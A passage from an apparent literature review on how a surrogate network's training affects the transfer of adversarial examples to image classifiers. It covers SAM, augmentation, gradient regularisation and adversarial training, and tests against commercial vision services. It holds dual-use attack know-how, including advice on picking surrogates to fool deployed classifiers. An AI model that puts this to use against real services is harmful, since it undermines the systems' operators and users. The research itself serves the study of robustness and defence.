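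They then trained five more surrogates, each with a single learning-rate cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak in transfer moved with the cut, although it was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25, before the network had finished its initial learning. With no cut, transfer levelled off without peaking. A long run therefore doesn't reduce transfer by itself. Transfer declines after the learning rate has dropped and the network has had time to settle.

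Gubri and colleagues also tested the claim that early checkpoints transfer well because networks learn robust features first. If that were the reason, a surrogate trained on images with mostly non-robust features should transfer better the longer it trains. They trained one surrogate mainly on robust features and another mainly on non-robust ones, using altered versions of CIFAR-10. Transfer from both peaked between about epochs 50 and 100 and then fell. In a second experiment, they used an ordinary surrogate to attack targets trained on each kind of feature, and the same surrogate epoch worked best against all of them.

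This is good evidence that robust features don't explain the peak. It is weaker evidence about the order in which networks learn features, because Gubri and colleagues infer that order from transfer rates. Benz and colleagues observed the order more directly, though on artificial images in which the two kinds of feature conflict.

Gubri and colleagues propose sharpness instead. Sharpness is how much the training loss can rise when someone changes the weights by a small amount:

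sharpness = max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + e) − L(w)

where L is the training loss, w the weights, e the change to them and ρ the largest change allowed. Consider two networks with a single weight each and losses of 0.5w² and 50w². Both have a loss of zero at w = 0. With ρ = 0.1, the loss of the first can rise to only 0.005, while the loss of the second can rise to 0.5. The second minimum is 100 times as sharp, although the two networks fit their training data equally well.

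Gubri and colleagues estimated sharpness for a real network from the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace sums the curvature in all directions. Both fell abruptly after each learning-rate cut, as transfer rose. Sharpness then rose slowly again and transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues compare the loss to a valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce from side to side above the floor. After a cut they descend, and with further training they fall into deep, narrow holes.

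Just after a cut in the learning rate, training and test accuracy can both jump, and the gap grows or shrinks depending on which jumps more. If the gap grew, it rose together with transfer in those few epochs, contrary to the hypothesis. Gubri and colleagues report only test accuracy, which rose at the end of training while transfer fell. If training accuracy was already close to 100% by then, the gap must have shrunk as transfer got worse.

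The decline in transfer resembles the overfitting that Rice and colleagues saw in adversarial training, which also began soon after the first learning-rate cut. This timing fits Wang and Farnia's hypothesis, under which the robust gap and the decline in transfer would begin to grow at about the same time. But Gubri and colleagues used ordinary rather than adversarial training for their surrogates, so the similar timing doesn't show that one process explains both results.

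### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If sharpness matters, reducing it deliberately should improve transfer. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this in two steps. It first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

e = ρ·∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖₂

SAM then calculates the gradient at w + e, returns to w, and updates the weights with that gradient instead of the one at w. This lowers the loss across a neighbourhood of the weights. Each update needs two gradient calculations, so SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

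People who use SAM to improve test accuracy usually choose a small ρ, such as 0.05. Gubri and colleagues found that a much larger value worked best for transfer, which they give as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the appendix. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 surrogates.

| Surrogate's training | Transfer, ImageNet | Test accuracy, ImageNet | Transfer, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
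|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8% | 75.7% | 56.1% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0% | not given | 70.2% | not given |
| SAM with large ρ | 48.8% | 74.5% | 85.5% | 94.6% |

SAM's advantage over early stopping was 28.8 points on ImageNet and 15.3 on CIFAR-10. The comparison was demanding because Gubri and colleagues stopped ordinary training at the epoch whose adversarial examples transferred best to a separate set of targets, rather than at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

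The improvement was much smaller between model families. On ImageNet, SAM raised transfer only from 1.8% to 4.0% against one vision transformer and from 3.3% to 8.2% against another. Transfer to the two transformers also didn't decline late in ordinary training, so the late decline that makes early stopping useful may be specific to convolutional targets, or too small to see at such low rates.

Test accuracy can't explain SAM's advantage, since it was about the same as in ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and lower on ImageNet. The generalisation gap might explain it, because SAM with a large ρ regularises strongly, and if it lowered training accuracy, it also narrowed the gap. But if the CIFAR-10 networks all fitted their training images almost perfectly, as ordinary networks often do, the gap would be about 5.5 points after ordinary training, 4.7 after SAM with the usual ρ, and 5.4 after SAM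 with the large ρ. The corresponding transfer rates were about 56%, 77% and 86%. The gap would then rank the two SAM settings in the wrong order, and it would be almost the same for ordinary training and large-ρ SAM, despite the 29-point difference in their transfer rates.

Regularisation didn't always improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues also varied weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting by penalising large weights. For ResNet-50, the best surrogate used the same weight decay as the targets, and a stronger penalty reduced transfer. For the smaller ResNet-18, a weaker penalty was best. Again they don't report the gaps, but if stronger weight decay narrowed them, a smaller gap went with lower transfer.

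Sharpness isn't necessarily the direct cause either. In a simple network with ReLUs, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged. The loss gradients with respect to the image and the adversarial examples therefore stay the same, but the sharpness generally changes. Sharpness, like the gap, affects these attacks only through the surrogate's input gradients. Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that SAM has effects besides reducing sharpness and suggest studying how those relate to transfer.

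### Whether the gap adds anything to sharpness

An attacker can measure both the gap and the sharpness of a surrogate without access to the target. The gap is cheaper to measure, because it needs only two accuracy figures. It would be worth having even alongside sharpness if, among checkpoints that are equally sharp, those with smaller gaps still transferred better. A regression could test this:

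transfer = a + b·sharpness + c·gap

If c is clearly negative, the gap contains information about transfer that sharpness doesn't. If c is close to zero, the gap is at best a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute to measure.

None of these studies ran such a test. Li and colleagues measured the gap but not sharpness, while Gubri and colleagues did the reverse. Miller and Vosoughi came closest. Their regression used gradient similarity, the curvature of the loss around the input, and the surrogate's architecture to predict the targets' accuracy under attack, and it explained 68% of the variance. They didn't include the gap as a variable, although they could have, because they had saved every checkpoint.

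Even then, we would learn little from a regression on one run. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so 90 of them provide much less evidence than 90 separately trained networks. A standard regression treats them as independent, so its significance tests overstate the certainty of the results. The gap and the learning-rate stage would also still change together.

A researcher could get round the second problem by moving the learning-rate cut, as Gubri and colleagues did. This would mean training surrogates with cuts at different epochs, repeating each run from several random starting points, and recording the gap, sharpness and transfer rate of every checkpoint. Varying the size of the training set as well would make the gap grow at different speeds under the same schedule. The researcher could then compare checkpoints at the same epoch and learning rate, with similar sharpness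 but different gaps.

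## Training methods that separate a small gap from high transfer

Spectral normalisation and early stopping usually narrow a surrogate's generalisation gap and improve transfer, but two methods are too few to show that narrowing the gap always helps. Data augmentation narrows the gap by altering the training images or their labels. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* compares four kinds of augmentation, and the two that narrowed the gap most made transfer much worse. One of these was cutmix, and on CIFAR-10 its strongest version reduced the gap from 5.6 to 4.1 points and average transfer from 81% to 19%.

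### Four kinds of augmentation

The researchers trained ResNet-18 surrogates from scratch on CIFAR-10. For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet classification. They repeated each setting with three random seeds and tested the adversarial examples on four other normally trained convolutional networks per dataset.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a cat and a truck might become one image labelled 70% cat and 30% truck. Cutmix pastes a patch of one image onto another and also mixes the labels. Cutout blanks out a random region and keeps the label. Label smoothing does not change the image but spreads part of the label over the wrong classes. At its strongest setting here, the correct class gets 0.5 and each of the other nine gets about 0.056.

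Each augmentation had five strength levels. For mixup and cutmix, strength is the chance of altering a training image, from 10% to 90%. The table shows the weakest and strongest levels of each augmentation. Transfer is averaged over the four target models, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate's training | Gap, CIFAR-10 (points) | Transfer, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNette | Transfer, ImageNette |
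|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.60 | 81% | 96.7% | 27% |
| Mixup, weakest | 4.96 | 60% | 97.1% | 17% |
| Mixup, strongest | 3.87 | 34% | 97.6% | 10% |
| Cutmix, weakest | 4.55 | 48% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Cutmix, strongest | 4.06 | 19% | 97.7% | 8% |
| Cutout, weakest | 4.91 | 80% | 96.9% | 26% |
| Cutout, strongest | 4.21 | 65% | 97.0% | 23% |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 5.16 | 50% | 97.5% | 11% |
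| Label smoothing, strongest | 5.65 | 53% | 98.0% | 9% |

With mixup and cutmix, stronger augmentation gives a smaller gap but a lower transfer rate, which is the opposite of what Wang and Farnia's hypothesis predicts. Cutout fits this pattern less well, because its strongest version has one of the smallest gaps but still transfers better than the weakest mixup. Across the nine CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between gap and transfer is +0.60 (calculated for this report from the paper's tables), whereas the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation.

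The paper conflicts with the claim that a smaller gap implies higher transfer, as well as with the looser idea that accurate models make good surrogates. It addresses the first claim explicitly, and its appendix lists training accuracy, test accuracy and gap for each surrogate. However, all nine CIFAR-10 surrogates classified at least 99.99% of their training images correctly, so the experiment can't separate the gap from test error. It also used the clean gap, whereas Wang and Farnia very likely measured the robust gap.

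The gaps come from one seed, while the transfer rates are averages over three. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.2 points. The 1.7-point reduction from strong mixup is much larger than that, but the 0.05-point increase from strong label smoothing is too small to distinguish from noise.

The gaps on ImageNette are hard to interpret. Strong cutmix has a training accuracy of 82.5% and a test accuracy of 97.7%, a gap of −15.3 points. Networks rarely do so much worse on their training images, so the researchers probably measured training accuracy on cropped or augmented images. If so, the negative gap mostly reflects how difficult those images were. Test accuracy is safer to use, and it rose in all eight augmented settings while transfer fell (though barely for weak cutout).

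Low transfer could also mean that PGD worked badly on the surrogate, so the paper repeats the test with AutoAttack, a group of attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-10, average transfer was then 66% for the ordinary surrogate, 36% for strong mixup and 22% for strong cutmix, so both methods still reduced transfer. For weak label smoothing it was 57%, and variation between seeds could explain the difference from 66%. Much of label smoothing's apparent harm on CIFAR-10 may therefore be specific to PGD. On ImageNette, label smoothing still reduced transfer from 26% to 10%.

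### Gradient similarity and the training data

The paper's explanation is that augmentation shifts the surrogate's training data away from the target's, so the two networks' loss gradients point in less similar directions. To test this, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of ResNet-18 surrogates and an ordinary VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10. It was 0.141 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.103 with cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with cutmix and 0.035 with mixup. Cutout, which changes pixels but not labels, reduced similarity the least. Even 0.141 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, but it is well above the magnitude of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in 3,072 dimensions.

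Smoothness changed less consistently. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing made the surrogate's loss smoother, while the other three augmentations mostly made it rougher. On ImageNette, label smoothing again made the loss smoother, and the others showed no clear trend. Label smoothing still usually reduced transfer, so a smoother loss doesn't make a good surrogate if its gradients no longer align with the target's.

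If the shift in training data is responsible, a surrogate trained with mixup should align better with a target that was also trained with mixup. It does, with a gradient similarity of 0.160 compared with 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate. But its adversarial examples fooled the target only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary surrogate's examples. Better alignment didn't improve transfer, possibly because mixup also made the surrogate's loss rougher. Gradient similarity is measured at the original image, and on a rough loss surface the gradient changes quickly as PGD moves away from that image.

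A regression across the paper's training methods supports this combined account. Smoothness and gradient similarity together explained 77% to 92% of the variance in transfer on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette, depending on the target model and the perturbation budget. Similarity usually had the stronger correlation with transfer. On CIFAR-10, larger budgets made smoothness matter more and similarity less, as one would expect if the attack moves further from the original image.

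Adding test accuracy and the rate at which the attack fooled the surrogate to the regression raised the explained variance by at most 5 percentage points. This analysis is close to the regression that the studies of single training runs lack. For surrogates that fit their training set perfectly, the gap would have added no more than test accuracy did.

### Regularising the gradients

The researchers also tried methods that smooth the surrogate without altering its training data. Input-gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss gradient to the training loss:

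ℓ(f(x), y) + λ·‖∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)‖

A larger λ penalises steep gradients more heavily. Jacobian regularisation penalises steep gradients of the network's raw class scores, and explicit gradient regularisation penalises the gradient with respect to the weights. The researchers also included SAM. The table uses the same attack and budget as before, and its similarities compare each model with the ordinary VGG-16.

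| Surrogate's training | Gap, CIFAR-10 (points) | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 | Transfer, CIFAR-10 | Transfer, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.60 | 0.141 | 81% | 27% |
| Input-gradient | 7.24 | 0.139 | 95% | 68% |
| Jacobian | 5.54 | 0.185 | 94% | 70% |
| Explicit gradient | 7.17 | 0.153 | 91% | 31% |
| SAM | 4.80 | 0.196 | 97% | 52% |
| SAM and input-gradient | 7.15 | 0.153 | 97% | 78% |
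| SAM and Jacobian | 4.84 | 0.219 | 98% | 77% |

Input-gradient regularisation raised transfer by 14 points while widening the gap by 1.6 points. SAM raised transfer by a similar amount, 16 points, while narrowing the gap by 0.8 points. The two combined methods transferred almost equally well, though their gaps differed by 2.3 points. Across these seven surrogates, the correlation between gap and transfer on CIFAR-10 is −0.08. Augmentation is therefore not the only reason the gap fails to predict transfer in these experiments.

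*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from models trained with SAM transferred better than those from models trained with input-gradient regularisation in 11 of 12 combinations of target and budget. The difference was clearest at the smallest budget, 4/255, where average transfer was 76% for SAM and 60% for input-gradient regularisation. On ImageNette, SAM did worse in 11 of 12 combinations. Results for input-gradient regularisation varied widely between seeds there, but Jacobian regularisation was steadier and beat SAM in all 12.

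None of the surrogate's own measurements predicts this reversal. Input-gradient regularisation gave the smoother surrogate on both datasets, while SAM gave the smaller gap and higher test accuracy on both. The datasets also differed in image size, architecture and whether training started from scratch. The researchers chose each method's strength to keep accuracy above 90%, not to make the methods comparable, so the order might differ at other strengths.

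In a less controlled comparison on ImageNet, the model with lower test accuracy also produced adversarial examples that transferred better. A vision transformer with large-scale pre-training and strong augmentation had 84.5% accuracy, and its examples fooled a DenseNet-121 37.6% of the time. The same architecture trained from scratch with SAM had 80.2% accuracy and a transfer rate of 69.9%. Pre-training, augmentation and SAM all differ between the two models, so the higher transfer rate can't be attributed to SAM alone.

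### Adversarial training and the little-robustness effect

Adversarial training complicates any comparison of gaps, because its effect on transfer depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. Transfer rises when the perturbations are small and falls again when they are large, a pattern that Springer and colleagues described in 2021 as the benefit of "a little robustness".

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) reproduced the pattern with ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their adversarial training budget. They attacked Swin-B, a vision transformer, using iterative FGSM with momentum and an L∞ budget of 16/255. Transfer was 41.2% from an ordinary surrogate, 88.4% from one with a training budget of 0.5/255, and 44.4% from one with a budget of 8/255. The weakest adversarial training more than doubled the transfer rate, while the strongest barely changed it.

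*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* again explains this through smoothness and gradient similarity. As the training budget grows, the smoothness of the surrogate's loss rises very quickly and then levels off, while its gradient similarity to ordinary targets keeps declining. At first the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, but later there is little smoothness left to gain. The paper attributes the declining similarity to perturbed training images that no longer resemble natural ones, which would make adversarial training another kind of shift in the training data. The measurements show both trends but don't directly test that cause.

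Adversarial training can improve transfer without shrinking the clean generalisation gap. One adversarially trained surrogate on CIFAR-10 had a gap of 5.70 points, almost the same as the ordinary surrogate's 5.60, but transferred better (87% against 81%). On ImageNette, adversarial training raised average transfer from 27% to 58%. This mismatch between gap and transfer doesn't affect Wang and Farnia's main comparisons, but it is a problem for an attacker who ranks a mixed collection of downloaded networks by their gaps.

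Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a small perturbation budget of 2/255, then tested transfer from four of them to eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. Adversarial training helped surrogates much more against adversarially trained targets than against ordinary ones. The adversarially trained targets averaged 48.09% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 13.16% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. Many of these targets make mistakes even on clean images (most of the adversarially trained convolutional networks classified 57% to 69% correctly), but this affects both figures equally.

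They suggest that robust networks learn features that correspond to recognisable parts of an object, and therefore share weaknesses. In one illustration, the robust network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary network relied more on feather texture and background. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that those features caused the transfer.

Other differences in training may also have contributed. The ordinary surrogates were pretrained networks from a public collection, while Awad and colleagues trained the robust ones themselves, with early stopping and, for the convolutional networks, no extra augmentation. If the makers of the public networks used strong augmentation, that alone could have made those networks worse surrogates. The paper shows that a training method can change transfer, but it doesn't report generalisation gaps, so we can't tell whether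 the gap would have predicted the change.

### An attack setting that reverses the ranking

The best surrogate can also depend on how the attacker runs the attack. Many attacks use input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step before calculating the gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on the surrogate's response to one exact image.

Jiang and Chen found that input diversity increases transfer from ordinary surrogates but reduces it from adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, it raised average transfer to four targets from 44.0% to 58.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each target showed the same pattern. The next table gives the results for the ResNet-50 networks with different training budgets.

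| Training budget | Transfer without input diversity | Transfer with input diversity | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Without input diversity, the surrogate with a budget of 4/255 leads the ordinary one by 21 points, and the surrogate with a budget of 8/255 leads it by 3. With input diversity, the 4/255 surrogate loses its lead and the 8/255 surrogate falls 16 points behind. The surrogates' generalisation gaps are the same in both cases, so a single ranking by gap can't match the order of transfer in both.

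Jiang and Chen propose, as a possible mechanism, that resizing averages out noise in the gradient, which helps transfer, but also pushes the gradient away from its original direction, which hurts it. To measure the noise, they compared the gradient at each image with the gradients at very slightly altered copies. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for a robust one, so the robust network had little noise to remove. A decision rule based on this measurement predicted whether input diversity would help for seven ImageNet surrogates they hadn't used to develop it, but it had no measured advantage over knowing how each surrogate was trained.

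The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10. At the usual setting, which applies the resizing half the time, four ordinary surrogates gained 2 to 4 points and two robust ones lost about 4. On CIFAR-100 the effect was within 1.5 points of zero and the reversal didn't appear. Jiang and Chen can't say whether the small images or the robust targets in that experiment were responsible.

Attacks with the same name can give very different transfer rates. For the same robust surrogate and target, Jiang and Chen obtained 68.6% with one software library and 42.2% with another, because the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preparation. It is therefore not safe to pool results from different papers to estimate a single relationship between gap and transfer.

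### Directions of change across the interventions

The table below compares each intervention with the same surrogate without it. The first ten rows give the CIFAR-10 results from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, the next two give Wang and Farnia's results, and the last two give Jiang and Chen's results on ImageNet. Wang and Farnia's figures are very likely for the robust gap and robust test accuracy. Six interventions usually narrowed the gap, and three of these raised transfer while the other three lowered it. Two other interventions raised transfer and widened the gap.

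| Intervention | Gap | Test accuracy | Input smoothness | Gradient similarity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | smaller | higher | mostly lower | lower | lower |
| Cutmix | smaller | higher | mostly lower | lower | lower |
| Cutout | smaller | higher | mostly lower | lower | lower, except when weak |
| Label smoothing | little change | little change | higher | lower | lower with PGD |
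| Input-gradient regularisation | larger | lower | much higher | little change | higher |
| Jacobian regularisation | little change | little change | much higher | higher | higher |
| Explicit gradient regularisation | larger | lower | higher | slightly higher | higher |
| SAM | smaller | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Adversarial training, small budget | little change | little change | higher | little change | mostly higher |
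| Adversarial training, large budget | not reported | not reported | much higher | lower | lower than with a small budget |
| Spectral normalisation | usually smaller | usually higher | not measured | not measured | higher |
| Early stopping | smaller | usually higher | not measured | not measured | higher |
| Input diversity, ordinary surrogate | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | higher |
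| Input diversity, robust surrogate | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | lower |

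## Comparisons across architectures and deployed services

An attacker who downloads a trained network has to choose a surrogate from models that differ in architecture, size, training data and accuracy all at once. The studies below compare surrogates in this setting and measure accuracy, capacity or robustness, but none reports the generalisation gap. Their results still limit what the gap could predict, because transfer varies widely with the target and the attack, neither of which affects the surrogate's gap.

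### Capacity and accuracy

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* compared surrogates by architecture, test accuracy and number of parameters. Its ImageNet experiments attacked a VGG-19 with examples made on a range of pretrained networks. Examples from surrogates with low test error and few parameters transferred best, while those from surrogates with high test error or many parameters transferred much worse.

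The paper gives no gaps for these networks, but its MNIST experiment allows a rough check. The surrogates were fully connected networks with two, four or eight hidden layers. All classified every training image and more than 98% of the test images correctly, so each gap was below 2 percentage points. The table shows transfer with FGSM and an L∞ budget of 40/255.

| Surrogate | Target with 2 layers | Target with 4 layers | Target with 8 layers |
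|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | – | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| 4 layers | 43.1% | – | 44.8% |
| 8 layers | 29.2% | 29.0% | – |

The eight-layer surrogate's transfer rate to the four-layer target was 19 points lower than the two-layer surrogate's. The paper doesn't list the surrogates' exact test accuracies, so the gap might still have ranked them correctly, but a difference of less than 2 points in the gap would then correspond to a 19-point difference in transfer. When Wang and Farnia normalised an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the gap fell by 20 points and transfer rose by only 6, so no single conversion from gap to transfer fits both cases.

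A small network isn't always a good surrogate. On CIFAR-10, examples made on LeNet, a very small, early convolutional network, fooled a DenseNet about 30% of the time, compared with 72% to 86% for examples made on a ResNet-20. LeNet's test accuracy was only 76.9%, and the paper suggests that LeNet's decision boundary therefore differed from those of the accurate networks. If LeNet also fitted its training images poorly, as small networks often do, its generalisation gap could have been small even though its examples transferred poorly.

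*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a related 2019 result from Demontis and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples transferred better from simpler and more strongly regularised surrogates. Demontis and colleagues defined complexity by how much the loss landscape varies, which is closer to input smoothness than to the generalisation gap. They also linked transfer to gradient alignment (gradient similarity). Their most complex surrogate was a two-layer neural network. When Mao and colleagues tried that architecture on photographs in ten classes, it classified only about 15% of test images correctly, so an attacker on a realistic task needs a larger network.

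### How much any surrogate-only score could explain

A surrogate's generalisation gap is a single number, so a forecast based on it is the same for every target. The ImageNet results in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* show how inaccurate that forecast is. The attack was a five-step FGSM with an L∞ budget of 15/255, on images that every network had classified correctly. The VGG networks used batch normalisation.

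| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4% | 58.0% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2% | – | 41.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 43.2% |
| VGG-13 | 26.8% | 10.8% | – | 90.7% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| VGG-16 | 26.1% | 11.1% | 91.1% | – | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 57.8% | – | 73.6% |
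| DenseNet-161 | 56.3% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% | – |

VGG-13 is the best surrogate against VGG-16, at 90.7%, and the worst against DenseNet-161, at 11.7%. DenseNet-121 reaches 57.8% against VGG-16 and 73.6% against DenseNet-161. Any score that depends only on the surrogate ranks VGG-13 and DenseNet-121 the same way for every target, so it can't rank them correctly for both of these.

Transfer is also asymmetric. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fool VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but examples made on VGG-13 fool DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence against explaining transfer by similar decision boundaries, since similarity is symmetric. Gradient similarity is symmetric too, so it can't explain the difference by itself. A property of the surrogate could, because swapping the two models changes the surrogate.

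The table also gives an upper limit for surrogate-only scores. Write t(s, v) for the transfer rate from surrogate s to target v. The most accurate forecast that ignores the target, in terms of squared error, is the surrogate's own average t̄ₛ. The largest share of the variance that any such score can explain is therefore

R²max = Σ (t̄ₛ − t̄)² / Σ (t(s, v) − t̄)²

where t̄ is the overall average and both sums run over all 30 pairs. For this table it is 29%. Even a perfect measurement of the surrogate would leave 71% of the variance unexplained.

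Most of that loss comes from two entries, the transfer rates between VGG-13 and VGG-16. Without them, R²max rises to 86%. So among these networks, the surrogate's own properties could explain most of the variation once the attacker knows whether the target is another VGG. Six surrogates are too few to generalise from, and the table doesn't show whether the generalisation gap is one of the useful properties. But it suggests that an attacker should find out the target's family first.

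Studies disagree even about how well examples from VGG transfer. According to Mao and colleagues, Su and colleagues found in 2018 that examples from VGG surrogates transferred well to all their ImageNet targets, while examples from other families almost never transferred outside their own family. The table above shows nearly the reverse. Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduces transfer, so it could explain part of the difference if Su and colleagues used VGG networks without it. As Mao and colleagues report it, Su and colleagues' result is about architecture, not the generalisation gap.

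### Attacks on commercial vision services

Mao and colleagues tested transfer against four deployed services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. Their surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers, with or without ImageNet pretraining. They trained these on ordinary, augmented or adversarially perturbed images and attacked each one with nine methods. Smaller tests of VGG and Inception brought the total to 180 settings, with 200 starting images for each of two tasks.

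The two tasks were recognising objects in ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. The services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels don't match the ImageNet classes. A service might label a picture of a baseball "sports" and "sphere". Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each class on each service and ignored labels with low confidence.

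They counted two kinds of success. The misclassification rate, which corresponds to an untargeted attack, is the share of examples for which the service no longer returns an acceptable label for the original class. The matching rate is the share for which it returns a label for the wrong class that the surrogate predicted. They treat this as targeted transfer, although the attacker needn't have chosen that class in advance. A service can return both the correct label and the surrogate's wrong one, so an example can match without counting as misclassified.

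The analysis was a hierarchical linear regression, which adds groups of variables one at a time. Nearly every variable is 1 if a condition applies and 0 otherwise:

rate = service + surrogate training + attack + surrogate depth + interactions

For example, the version with service, training and attack starts at 23.5% for Google. It adds 7.3 points for FGSM and subtracts 1.8 for a pretrained surrogate, which gives a predicted misclassification rate of 29.0%. The next table shows how much of the variance in the object task each stage explained.

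| Variables included | Misclassification | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 64.5% | 38.2% |
| + pretraining, augmentation, adversarial training | 65.6% | 43.0% |
| + attack | 89.9% | 58.7% |
| + surrogate depth | 89.9% | 58.7% |
| + interactions between surrogate variables | 90.2% | 59.4% |

Everything that varied about the surrogate added less than 2 percentage points to the explained variance in misclassification, while the attack added 24. For matching, the surrogate variables added between 5 and 6 points. If the generalisation gap varied among these surrogates, it explained little of the variation in untargeted success beyond what the other variables explained. However, the surrogates were all ResNets, and the choice of surrogate might have mattered more in a more varied collection.

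The most surprising result was that pretraining, which made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. The increase in the matching rate is large relative to the average of 6.6% across the four services. In the face task, pretraining raised the rate at which services mistook women for men by 1.9 points and the rate at which they mistook men for women by 1.3 points.

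Mao and colleagues measured accuracy but not the generalisation gap. In the object task, however, pretraining moved targeted and untargeted transfer in opposite directions, so a rule that smaller gaps improve both would fail for one of them whether the gap widened or narrowed. Wang and Farnia tested only untargeted attacks, so their claim could still be consistent with this result if pretraining widened the gap.

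Mao and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a network a decision boundary that differs from the target's, which hurts untargeted attacks, but that the network also represents each class better, which helps targeted ones. They propose that this matters less on simple tasks such as the two-class one. However, they retrained only the last layer of each pretrained network for the object task and all the layers for the face task, and this difference could explain the different results instead of task difficulty.

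The reported standard errors also look too small. The regression for the object task has 648 rows, but these come from only 18 combinations of depth, pretraining and training data, and rows that share a surrogate aren't independent evidence about surrogates.

The same problem affects a separate comparison of VGG networks. Examples from VGG-16 were misclassified at a rate 7.8 points higher than those from VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were no better than VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that a medium depth is best. Their conclusion conflicts with the earlier advice to prefer small networks, but it rests on one depth out of four, and another VGG-16 might not have the same advantage.

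Untargeted success may depend less on the surrogate than it appears to, because part of what looks like transfer may just be damage to the image. Without using gradients, Mao and colleagues changed every colour value at random, up or down by a tenth of its full range, and repeated this up to 1,000 times until the surrogate made a mistake. The resulting images had misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on Amazon, higher than many gradient attacks achieved with the same L∞ budget. Across the attacks, the misclassification rate had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the L2 length of the perturbation.

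Mao and colleagues also looked for predictors of transfer in the adversarial examples themselves, such as the margin by which the surrogate's score for the wrong class exceeds its next-highest score. Doubling all of the surrogate's raw scores doubles this margin without changing its answers. The margin between probabilities is less sensitive to such scaling, and transfer rose almost linearly with it. An attacker can calculate this margin without access to the service and use it to compare how well examples made on the same surrogate are likely to transfer, which the generalisation gap does not allow.

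### Robustness and the target's defences

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025) reports the correlations mentioned earlier, of −0.5 to 0.5, between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer rate. The paper ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy on test images under AutoAttack, draws ten surrogates from the ranking, and calculates one correlation for each of nine attack methods.

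These correlations don't test Wang and Farnia's hypothesis, because they use accuracy under AutoAttack on test images alone, and a robust generalisation gap also depends on accuracy on perturbed training images.

The paper's comparison of defended and undefended models is more informative. The table gives the targets' average error on CIFAR-10 under one attack, VNI-FGSM, with a budget of 8/255. Without an attack, the error was 6.0% for undefended targets and 12.3% for defended ones.

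| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Defended, middle of the ranking | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The undefended surrogates do far better against undefended targets and much worse against defended ones. This is the same kind of reversal as with VGG-13 and DenseNet-121, but here the target's training causes it.

For one attack in the study, it is also unclear when the attacker should measure the surrogate's gap. LGV, which Li and colleagues used as a baseline, keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before making the adversarial examples. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it raised the error of undefended targets to 95.5%, while the next-best attack reached 32.8%. The paper suggests that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness. If so, an attacker who measures the gap of the downloaded network is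 measuring a different model from the one that makes the examples.

### Features that models share

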